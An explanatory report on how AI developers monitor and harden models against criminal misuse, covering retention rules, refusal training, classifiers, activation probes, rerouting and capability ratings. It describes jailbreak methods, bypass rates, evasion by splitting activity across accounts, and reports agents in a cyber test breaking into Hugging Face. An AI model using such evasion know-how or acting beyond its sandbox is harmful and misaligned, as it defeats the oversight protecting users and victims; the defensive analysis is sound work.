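# Who monitors and hardens AI models against criminal use: the responsibilities of developers and security researchers

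## What criminal misuse of AI models is, and who is in a position to notice it

Criminal misuse of an AI model means using it to plan, prepare or carry out a crime, such as breaking into a computer network, extorting the network's owner or defrauding a stranger online. The models involved are general-purpose, and most are large language models, which take a written request (a prompt) and return text or computer code (an output). Two of the best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Programmers and network defenders use these models for legitimate work, and the abilities that make them useful for that work also help criminals.

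Developers harden their models by adding safeguards that make misuse more difficult, and they monitor use to find accounts that belong to threat actors (people or groups who carry out or attempt malicious activity). OpenAI began publishing reports of what it finds in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That count includes covert propaganda as well as crime. Security researchers outside the AI companies usually start with a victim's computer or a criminal's server. When someone uses a model to write a fraudulent email, the developer may have the prompt without knowing whether the email was sent, and the victim who receives it doesn't know what wrote it.

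### Intrusion, malware, extortion and fraud

An intrusion is entry into a computer system without the owner's permission. Malware is software written to do harm. For example, a remote-access trojan lets an outsider operate someone's computer from a distance, and a credential stealer copies saved passwords. In extortion, criminals threaten to publish stolen data or leave files locked unless the victim pays. Fraud relies on a person believing a false story and does not require a break-in.

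One operation often involves several of these. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts, who gathered exposed passwords and access keys, used them to enter companies' systems, copied customer data and threatened to leak it. Government spies use many of the same methods, and both companies report on them too.

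OpenAI divides a typical scam into the "ping" (a message out of the blue), the "zing" (an effort to make the target excited or frightened) and the "sting" (taking the money or information). Scammers use models at each stage, mostly for routine tasks such as translating and writing website text and social media posts. One scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, also used ChatGPT to organise schedules and allocate desks and dormitory places. Other uses are more elaborate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, whose operators typed some prompts by hand and left other work to an automated chatbot. The frauds in which Anthropic (2025) found AI in use included a shop for stolen payment cards, a service supplying synthetic identities and the profiling of victims from stolen data.

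### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe intrusions with a shared catalogue called ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The version in use in early 2026 has 14 stages. Attackers first study a target and collect the tools, web addresses and accounts they will need. They get in, often with a stolen password or by phishing (tricking someone with a false message), and run their own code. Once inside, they set up a way to return, gain administrator powers, hide from security software, gather more passwords, map the network and move from one machine to the next. They collect the files they want, control the infected machines through a remote channel and copy the data out. The last stage is damage, such as encrypting or destroying files. Real attackers skip stages and go back to earlier ones.

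*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used the catalogue to sort the behaviour of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the account holders used AI at all 14 stages, but very unevenly. About 69% sought help developing tools, mostly malware, and 84.4% sought help evading defences, but only 6.5% used a model to move through a network they had already entered. Much of this work happens before there is a victim, when the company that holds the prompts may be the only outside party able to notice it.

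In the second half of the year, Guru and colleagues recorded 12% fewer instances of tool development and 8.9% more instances of listing the user accounts on a system, which attackers normally do after breaking in. The share of accounts they scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56%, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample is also biased because Anthropic chose accounts it knew enough about to classify. It excludes criminals Anthropic never caught and anyone who used only another company's model.

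### Why harmful requests look ordinary

A dual-use request is one whose answer would help both a defender and an attacker. The standard example is a request to show that a software flaw can be exploited. The software's owner may want proof before paying for a repair, and an intruder could use the same proof to break in. OpenAI places ordinary tasks like translating a text, modifying code and creating a website in what it calls a "gray zone", because the same request may be innocent or part of a crime. In 2025 the company banned a Russian-speaking malware developer whose outright requests for malicious programs were refused. Most of the developer's prompts that did get answers were for components, such as code for reading the passwords stored in a browser, which the developer then probably assembled elsewhere.

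Whether a request is criminal depends on who owns the system, whether they agreed and what happens to the output afterwards. Prompts seldom include this information, and a criminal can lie about it. OpenAI's investigators say they could not verify what the malware developer did outside ChatGPT. Even a prompt that contains the text of a scam is weak evidence of misuse, since by OpenAI's own estimate people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them.

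Several requests together can reveal more than any one of them. Developers use classifiers, smaller automated models that label a prompt, an output or a conversation as allowed or suspect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives data extortion as an example of misuse that its classifiers can find only by looking across many requests. Misuse is also easier to recognise when the model does more of the attack itself. In most of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack directly, so the prompts and outputs could include commands aimed at a real victim's machines. Anthropic picked those cases because they were notable, and they are not typical of misuse. An authorised tester's session may also contain the same commands.

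### How people reach a model, and what companies keep

Whether anyone can review many requests together depends on how the user accesses the model. The rules below are current as of late 2026.

The developer of a chat product holds its signed-in users' account details and conversations. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company saves chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it needs them longer for security or legal reasons. Anthropic also removes deleted consumer chats within 30 days. But if its automated systems have flagged a chat as breaking its usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the accompanying safety scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

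A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send prompts directly to a model. The software presents an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer but not the person using it, who may be one of that customer's thousands of users or a thief. Anthropic found criminals stealing keys partly so that their activity would appear under the owner's name. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same period for its API, and the longer limits again apply to flagged material.

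Some business customers handle medical or commercial secrets and do not want developers to store their prompts and outputs. Developers offer them an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI holds the customers it approves for this responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies. It has also introduced a version in which automated safety checks continue, and it reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models.

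A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files, run commands and correct its own mistakes with little supervision. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the banned accounts in their study had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. The results of each command go back to the model, so the record of a session can show much more of what a user did than a chat can. Where that record goes depends on whether the agent runs through a consumer plan, an API customer's workspace or a cloud company.

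Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft sell access to models, including other firms', through their own data centres, and the developer may see none of the prompts or outputs. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps no prompts or outputs for some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, it normally keeps them for up to 30 days, a requirement Anthropic introduced for its most capable models in June 2026. AWS staff may review this content, but AWS does not pass it to Anthropic. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and eligible customers can ask to be exempted from this storage.

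The other hosts also make exceptions. For Google models below its most advanced tier, Google Cloud stores data for up to 90 days to monitor for abuse, and authorised employees may assess flagged prompts. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from the logging. Microsoft analyses prompts and outputs for patterns of abuse, but customers it manages directly can apply to modify that monitoring.

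The remaining route is to download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. Anyone can run such a model on a private machine, and its developer then receives no record of the prompts.

### What each party can see

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, outputs and account details on its own services | What users do with an output elsewhere; content that a cloud host keeps to itself |
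| Cloud host | Its customers' accounts, and any prompts it retains | The people using a customer's product |
| Business that builds on a model | Its own users and their behaviour in its product | The same people's use of other services |
| Victim and incident responders (specialists who investigate a break-in) | Fraudulent messages, malware, sign-in records, losses | Which model, if any, the attackers used |
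| Security firms | Traces from many clients' networks; criminals' servers and web addresses | Prompts, unless criminals leave them exposed |
| Academics | Published cases, criminal forums, the results of their own experiments | Most private logs and live investigations |
| Police | Victims' reports, and records they can compel companies to produce | Crimes nobody reports; records nobody kept |

Some organisations belong in several rows. Google develops the Gemini models, sells cloud services and owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, so it can compare a prompt with the damage that results, which few other companies can do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's casework, on Gemini and on the group's own research.

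Developers sometimes connect the use of their models to a crime by luck. One group of scammers sent its bulk text messages to an OpenAI investigator, who could then follow the fraud into WhatsApp. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points, so each developer sees only part of the operation.

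### Three kinds of security researcher

"Security researcher" covers people with quite different jobs, and their prompts can alarm a monitoring system for different reasons.

Security firms and AI developers employ threat intelligence analysts to track criminals. These analysts identify threat actors, their methods, and the servers and web addresses they use. They ask models to explain captured malware or translate messages between thieves, so their prompts contain a lot of criminal material that other people wrote.

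Penetration testers attack computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Bug hunters do similar work for companies that publicly offer to pay for reported flaws. Their requests to an AI model may match an intruder's word for word, and the model's developer may never see the contract or web page that grants permission. A record of legitimate work does not prove that a request is legitimate either. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected payments of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

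Researchers who test a model's safeguards attack the model itself by sending it prompts that the developer forbids, to find out which ones it answers. Some work under contract to the developer and others independently. In the logs, an independent tester can look just like an abuser. Red teaming is authorised testing that imitates an attacker, and the term can refer to tests of a company's network or of a model's safeguards.

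### An invented phishing operation

Suppose three people decide to steal from companies that import furniture.

1. On day 1, one of them opens an account on a chat product and asks how importers pay foreign suppliers and who normally approves the invoices. The developer holds the prompt, but a bookkeeping student might send the same one. Nobody else can see it.
2. On day 2 the same account holder asks for a polite email telling a customer that invoices have moved to a new website, and then for forty versions under different suppliers' names. One such email is routine business. Forty form a pattern that the developer could notice.
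3. On day 3 a second member uses a stolen API key to build a copy of an email sign-in page. The developer sees a request from the small software firm that owns the key. The firm could notice the extra charges. If it had bought its access through a cloud host, any stored prompts might sit with the host instead.
4. On day 5 the group registers a web address one letter away from a real supplier's and puts the page there. The company that sold the address could notice, as could security firms that scan new registrations for imitations. The AI developer has nothing to see.
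5. On day 6 the group emails sixty importers. Mail filters stop some of the messages. One recipient alerts her IT department, which sends the web address to a security firm as an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that lets others recognise the same attack.
6. On day 7 a clerk at another importer types his password into the page, and the group enters his mailbox. The importer's records show a sign-in from an unfamiliar country, if anyone checks them.
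7. On day 9 the group pastes a genuine exchange between the clerk and a supplier into the chat product and asks for a reply in the same tone, with new bank details. OpenAI has seen scammers paste in their targets' messages like this. It is the developer's best chance to recognise the fraud, because the prompt now contains other people's correspondence and a change of bank account.
8. On day 16 the importer pays $48,000 into the group's account. A bank might question the transfer. If neither bank does, the theft stays hidden until day 30, when the real supplier asks for its money.

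The importer calls in incident responders and goes to the police on day 36. Together, the responders and police have the emails, the web address, the sign-in records and a bank account number, none of which indicates that an AI model was used. If the police suspected one and asked the developer, a log of the day 3 request would have expired by day 33 under a 30-day limit, unless the developer had flagged it and kept it longer. The developer would still have the chats if the group had not deleted them. If the group deleted them on the day the money arrived, the developer could have erased its last copies by day 46.

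## Hardening a model: refusal training, real-time blocking and staged release

In the phishing example, the developer's record of the request made with the stolen key could expire before the police asked for it. A safeguard that acts before the answer reaches the user does not depend on such a record. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, run automated checks on prompts and outputs, send suspect requests to a weaker model, and withhold their most capable models from the general public. Each of these measures sometimes fails, so developers use several at once, which Anthropic calls "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

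### Training a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing and code, some of it about hacking. The developer then trains it further on examples of how it should respond. To teach refusals, the developer writes a policy on what the model may help with, gathers requests that it allows and requests that it forbids, and rewards responses that follow it. For codex-1, an early coding model, OpenAI wrote a detailed policy on malware and built software that generated prompts, code snippets and computer set-ups as training material. A model trained this way can then refuse requests without a second system running alongside it.

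A coding agent can do harm by running commands as well as by writing answers. OpenAI therefore added simulated working environments to the training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in which the model also had to act safely. It based some of these on real sessions involving security work. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

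OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often each model refused a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks with its other safeguards switched off. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly and the gap is probably wider than it would be in ordinary use. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so it is less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's prompts.

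An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Astra has other safeguards, but a per-prompt refusal rate still overstates a model's safety against a persistent user. A model can also score higher by refusing more requests of every kind. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in the same family, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

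No amount of refusal training reveals the intent behind a dual-use request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes that developers judge what is being requested, by five properties:

- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much damage the attack could do
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for it
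- how technically complex it is.

Under such a policy, users gain less by lying about their purpose, but a penetration tester and an intruder who ask for the same exploit still get the same response.

OpenAI gives Astra two refusal boundaries. It applies the stricter one to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and the model then refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer. This partly addresses the difficulty of judging a request from the prompt alone, because the account's earlier behaviour supplies some of the missing information.

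### Measuring a blocking system

Because training does not stop every harmful answer, developers add separate systems that can block a prompt or an output. Three measures of such a system's performance are the share of attacks it stops, the share of legitimate requests it blocks by mistake (false refusals), and the extra computing it requires.

The first two figures depend on each other. A classifier usually gives each piece of text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false refusals at the same threshold.

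Even a low rate of false refusals matters because criminals are a small minority of users. Suppose a model handles a million sessions, 100 of them criminal. A classifier that stops 90% of the criminal sessions and 0.5% of the others would stop 90 criminal sessions and about 5,000 legitimate ones. To stop only 90 legitimate sessions, the developer would need a false refusal rate of about 0.009%.

Published figures on blocking are hard to compare because companies count different things. Some count blocked queries, while others count sessions with at least one block, and a long session has many more chances to trigger one.

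### Classifiers on prompts and outputs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 screened for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the output as the model produced it. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system required 23% more compute and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its practical use.

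Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, rebuilt the system in stages. They first replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that assesses the output together with the prompt, since text that looks harmless by itself may be harmful as an answer to a particular question. This used 50% more computing than the old pair, so they added a classifier that needs less computing to screen all the traffic first. It passes suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier rather than refusing them itself, so its false alarms do little harm. In the final version, a probe that reads the model's internal activity does this screening instead.

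For each version, testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counts as a serious bypass in the table if it worked on more than five of them.

| Version | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
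| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clearly large. The evidence that the new design is harder to bypass is weaker, because testers found so few bypasses of any version. They found one in 198,000 attempts, when the old design's rate would have produced about four. The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the starting point. It is steep when measured from the original 2025 system, which refused 0.38%, but smaller when measured from Anthropic's updated version of the old design, which refused only 0.073%. Two of the newer versions also refused less than the final one.

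A universal jailbreak was defined as a single method that got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found one for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Experts outside the main testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with the low-compute classifier, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

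None of these tests involved cybercrime. Far more people have an everyday reason to ask about software flaws than about nerve agents, so a cybersecurity classifier receives many more innocent requests that resemble harmful ones.

OpenAI uses a similar system for Astra, but this one covers cybersecurity. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about security or biology. A reasoning model trained on OpenAI's categories of harm then examines the response and blocks it if it is too dangerous. For users outside OpenAI's verified-access programme, the system restricts large-scale automated searches for software flaws and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together, even though defenders also do both.

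### Probes that read a model's internal activity

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each one it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the token and its context. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the simplest kind, the probability that the text is harmful is

p = σ(w · a + b)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights learned in training, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has computed the activations anyway, so the extra work is slight. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate language model used as a classifier would need about 8 billion.

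The probe has to score an answer before it is finished, but each of its training examples has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with an ordinary paragraph, so Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. This let the probe rate the ordinary opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not cause a false alarm. The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone.

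Google and Reflection AI, an American developer, have built probes for cyber misuse. Google trained and tested its probes on ordinary traffic and on what *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls "hard negatives", harmless security requests that superficially resemble attacks. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled these requests.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reflection AI probe, which runs on the company's Beam model. The researchers divided long coding-agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk as harmful or harmless. With about a million labelled chunks, the probe could learn where in a session the harm occurred. It also carries information forward from token to token, so earlier messages affect later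 scores.

They set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. It then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose model instructed to act as a classifier, caught 72.7%. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56%. Running the probe on a fifth graphics processor, alongside the four that ran Beam, reduced the system's output by 0.6%. When the probe shared one of the four instead, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

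The probe did less well on isolated requests, which are closer to what a chat product receives. At the strictest setting, it caught 67.6% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless security questions. Kimi K3 caught fewer, 57.6%, but wrongly flagged only 0.13%. When Alfano and colleagues compared the systems at equally low false-alarm rates, all three text classifiers they tried beat the probe. The text classifiers also flagged almost none of the 3,217 coding sessions, but they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm because they classified each session as a whole.

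Two features of the study probably make the probe look more effective than it is. Alfano and colleagues left out of the test any chunk that the labelling model could not classify as harmful or harmless, and these are likely to be the hardest cases for a real system. They also replayed successful attacks on Beam that an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a security-testing company, had found. With the probe in place, the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had never encountered the probe and could not adapt to it. Even so, at least one unnoticed attack worked for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

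OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6 and kept them for higher-risk uses of Astra. If the probes detect signs in the activations that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The answer then either resumes or ends. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new probes for every model it releases.

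### Anthropic's categories of cyber request

A classifier can only be as sensible as the rules it enforces. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which applied until October 2026, divided the requests that the company blocked into two categories:

- **Prohibited uses** have almost no legitimate defensive purpose. Anthropic's examples were writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and copying out data on a mass scale. Users could not apply to have these blocks lifted.
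- **High-risk dual-use work** has legitimate defensive applications, such as exploiting a software flaw or building tools for offensive security testing. Anthropic blocked it by default, but security professionals could apply for permission to do it.

The distinction depends on how often an activity has a legitimate purpose, which Anthropic can estimate without knowing anything about the person asking. The company also accepts that its classifiers block people who have done nothing wrong. Its *Usage Policy* states that being blocked is not in itself a sign of a violation.

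Anthropic changed its rules on October 6, 2026, when it introduced several levels of access for verified users. *Cyber Verification Program* lists activities that stay forbidden at every level, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unusable), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with "stated malicious intent", which applies only when users state their intent. Unlike the older examples, which were types of technical work, the items on the new list are mostly effects and purposes, which are harder to infer from a piece of code.

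For Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, Anthropic set the classifiers to block more than these categories required, including some requests it knew were probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. The margin is meant to allow for the mistakes classifiers make near the boundary. If the boundary is some distance from the dangerous material, a user who gets slightly past it still gets little that would help in an attack.

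Within days, a dispute arose over what counts as a failure. Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

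According to Anthropic, the researchers had reached only the safety margin. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flags a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

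### Rerouting requests to a weaker model

A system that detects a suspect request can pass it to another model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about offensive cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user sees a notice. This still helps legitimate users and limits attackers to what the older model can provide.

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes safeguards for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index of AI ability, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Both figures are averages over all kinds of work, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns people who use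 Fable for cybersecurity to expect high rates of switching, even though the model can help with routine tasks.

How disruptive a false alarm is depends partly on how switching is set up. In Anthropic's apps, switching is on by default, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes back. API customers have to set it up themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request.

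OpenAI introduced rerouting in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company at first applied these checks to whole accounts but planned to apply them to individual requests in most cases. According to OpenAI, some GPT-5.6 users whose requests needed extra checks could wait or retry with a faster, less capable model.

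Rerouting a request to a less capable model withholds only the help that model can't give. In the Amazon case, Opus 4.8 and other models found the same flaws as Fable 5, so rerouting those requests to Opus 4.8 would have withheld nothing unless its own safeguards stopped them. A developer also has to reconsider the pairing with each release, because today's safe alternative may have been the most capable model a few months earlier.

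### Fable and Mythos: one model with different safeguards

Before Fable 5, Anthropic had kept its most capable model from the public. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of network defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. It hoped to release models of that ability more widely once it had strong enough safeguards.

In June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to anyone and ran with the classifiers described above. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The two perform effectively the same when no classifier triggers, so Fable 5 users lose nothing on tasks such as spreadsheets or large programming jobs. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions of both.

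In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. When an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. Longer tasks are harder to protect. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a short initial test, although outside testers had not found one in more than 1,000 hours of looking.

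Splitting a model this way leaves the dangerous abilities in the public version, where anyone who gets past the classifiers can use them. Etay Maor, who runs threat intelligence at the security company Cato Networks, made this point to SC Media and called the safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades". He expects them to slow attackers down but not to stop those with the time and resources to keep trying. A criminal could also get the restricted version, which has fewer safeguards, by taking over a trusted customer's account. OpenAI includes compromised accounts among the threats it plans for.

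### Capability ratings and the release of Astra

Developers decide which models need these precautions by testing what the models can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a model must have. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and applied the rating as a precaution.

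The level above is "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity.
- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

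On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. The framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release, because a model at this level could do damage from inside the company by taking unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, limited who could use them and monitored Astra's activity whenever it used tools. Some of the delay had a separate cause. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks to improve its isolation and monitoring after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

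By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while working on it. In longer tests, company experts gave Astra a goal but no advice. It took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

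An outside evaluation by the security company Irregular had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evidence that Astra can defeat such targets therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests.

The rating delayed the release and changed its terms. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards, the company's leadership judged them sufficient, and Astra became widely available on September 3. Most users got it with the full set of cyber safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with verified defenders to follow.

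OpenAI also added a monitor that looks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, users may be able to review a paused task and let it continue, but through the API the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

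Later in September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High for cybersecurity. Seven months earlier, only one of its models had that rating.

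## Monitoring prompts, outputs and account activity

The classifiers on Astra and Fable must allow or stop an exchange within moments. Developers also examine activity afterwards, over days or weeks, to find accounts whose purpose isn't clear from any single exchange. They log what users send and receive, run automated checks on the logs, summarise long sessions, assess each account's behaviour as a whole, look for links to other accounts and pass the most worrying cases to human reviewers.

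### Logs

Besides prompts and responses, OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain information derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI also holds account, usage and billing records, which don't include prompts or responses. If a customer arranges for OpenAI not to store that text, OpenAI therefore still has a record of who paid and how much they used the model.

The text is more informative but much harder to review. A single exchange with a model that operates a computer can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and a busy account may produce hundreds of exchanges. People can read only a small part of this, so the next steps are mostly ways to choose which part.

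### Flags and summaries

A classifier can flag an exchange for later review without interrupting it. Because the user notices nothing, a developer can flag more exchanges than it blocks. Each mistaken flag still takes up a reviewer's time and may expose an innocent person's conversation to a stranger. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, Anthropic's early description of its methods, explains that the company tracked violations by user and by customer. Once an account passed certain thresholds, the system took automatic action or queued the account for review.

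Counting violations does not detect misuse when no single exchange breaks a rule. Someone who asks a model to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Pre-release tests had shown that the feature could help spammers, so Anthropic prepared a way to switch it off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

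Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic looked for patterns across exchanges:

1. A language model condenses each exchange into a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and anything that happened outside the conversation as a result.
2. The model then takes hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing representative exchanges.
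3. It assigns the pattern to a tier of harm, using examples that Anthropic supplies for each tier.
4. Human reviewers read the reports that this classification singles out and check the exchanges they cite.

Anthropic also instructs the model to flag obvious harm that is not on the list. For example, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret because the summariser reads text written by the people it is meant to catch, who could try to manipulate it.

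Anthropic's safeguards team compared a sample of summaries with the original exchanges and rated 96% of them accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. These figures cover only summaries of single exchanges. A report on a whole account contains broader inferences and is harder to check. Reviewers read the report first, then read the exchanges only if they agreed that the report indicated a violation. This process can expose false alarms but would seldom reveal an abuser whose report looked innocent.

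By February 2025, the worst misuse Sumers and colleagues had found, excluding activity by known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method detects intrusions.

### How weak evidence adds up

A simple calculation shows why a series of requests can be suspicious when each one is not. Suppose that 100 of a million accounts belong to criminals, and that criminals are twice as likely as other users to make certain kinds of request. If the requests were independent pieces of evidence, the odds that an account was criminal after *n* of them would be

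odds = (100 / 999,900) × 2ⁿ

After one such request, the probability is still only 0.02%. After ten it is about 9%, and after fifteen about 77%.

The formula exaggerates how fast suspicion should grow because real requests are not independent. A penetration tester might send all fifteen in an afternoon for one innocent reason. The formula also shows how a criminal can keep suspicion low by opening several accounts. Splitting fifteen requests equally between three accounts leaves each at about 0.3%, unless the developer realises that the accounts belong together.

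Some attacks on a model's safeguards can also be detected only by looking at many prompts together. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, the attacker keeps resubmitting a prompt with small changes until the model answers. One variation may look like a clumsy question, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for hundreds of them.

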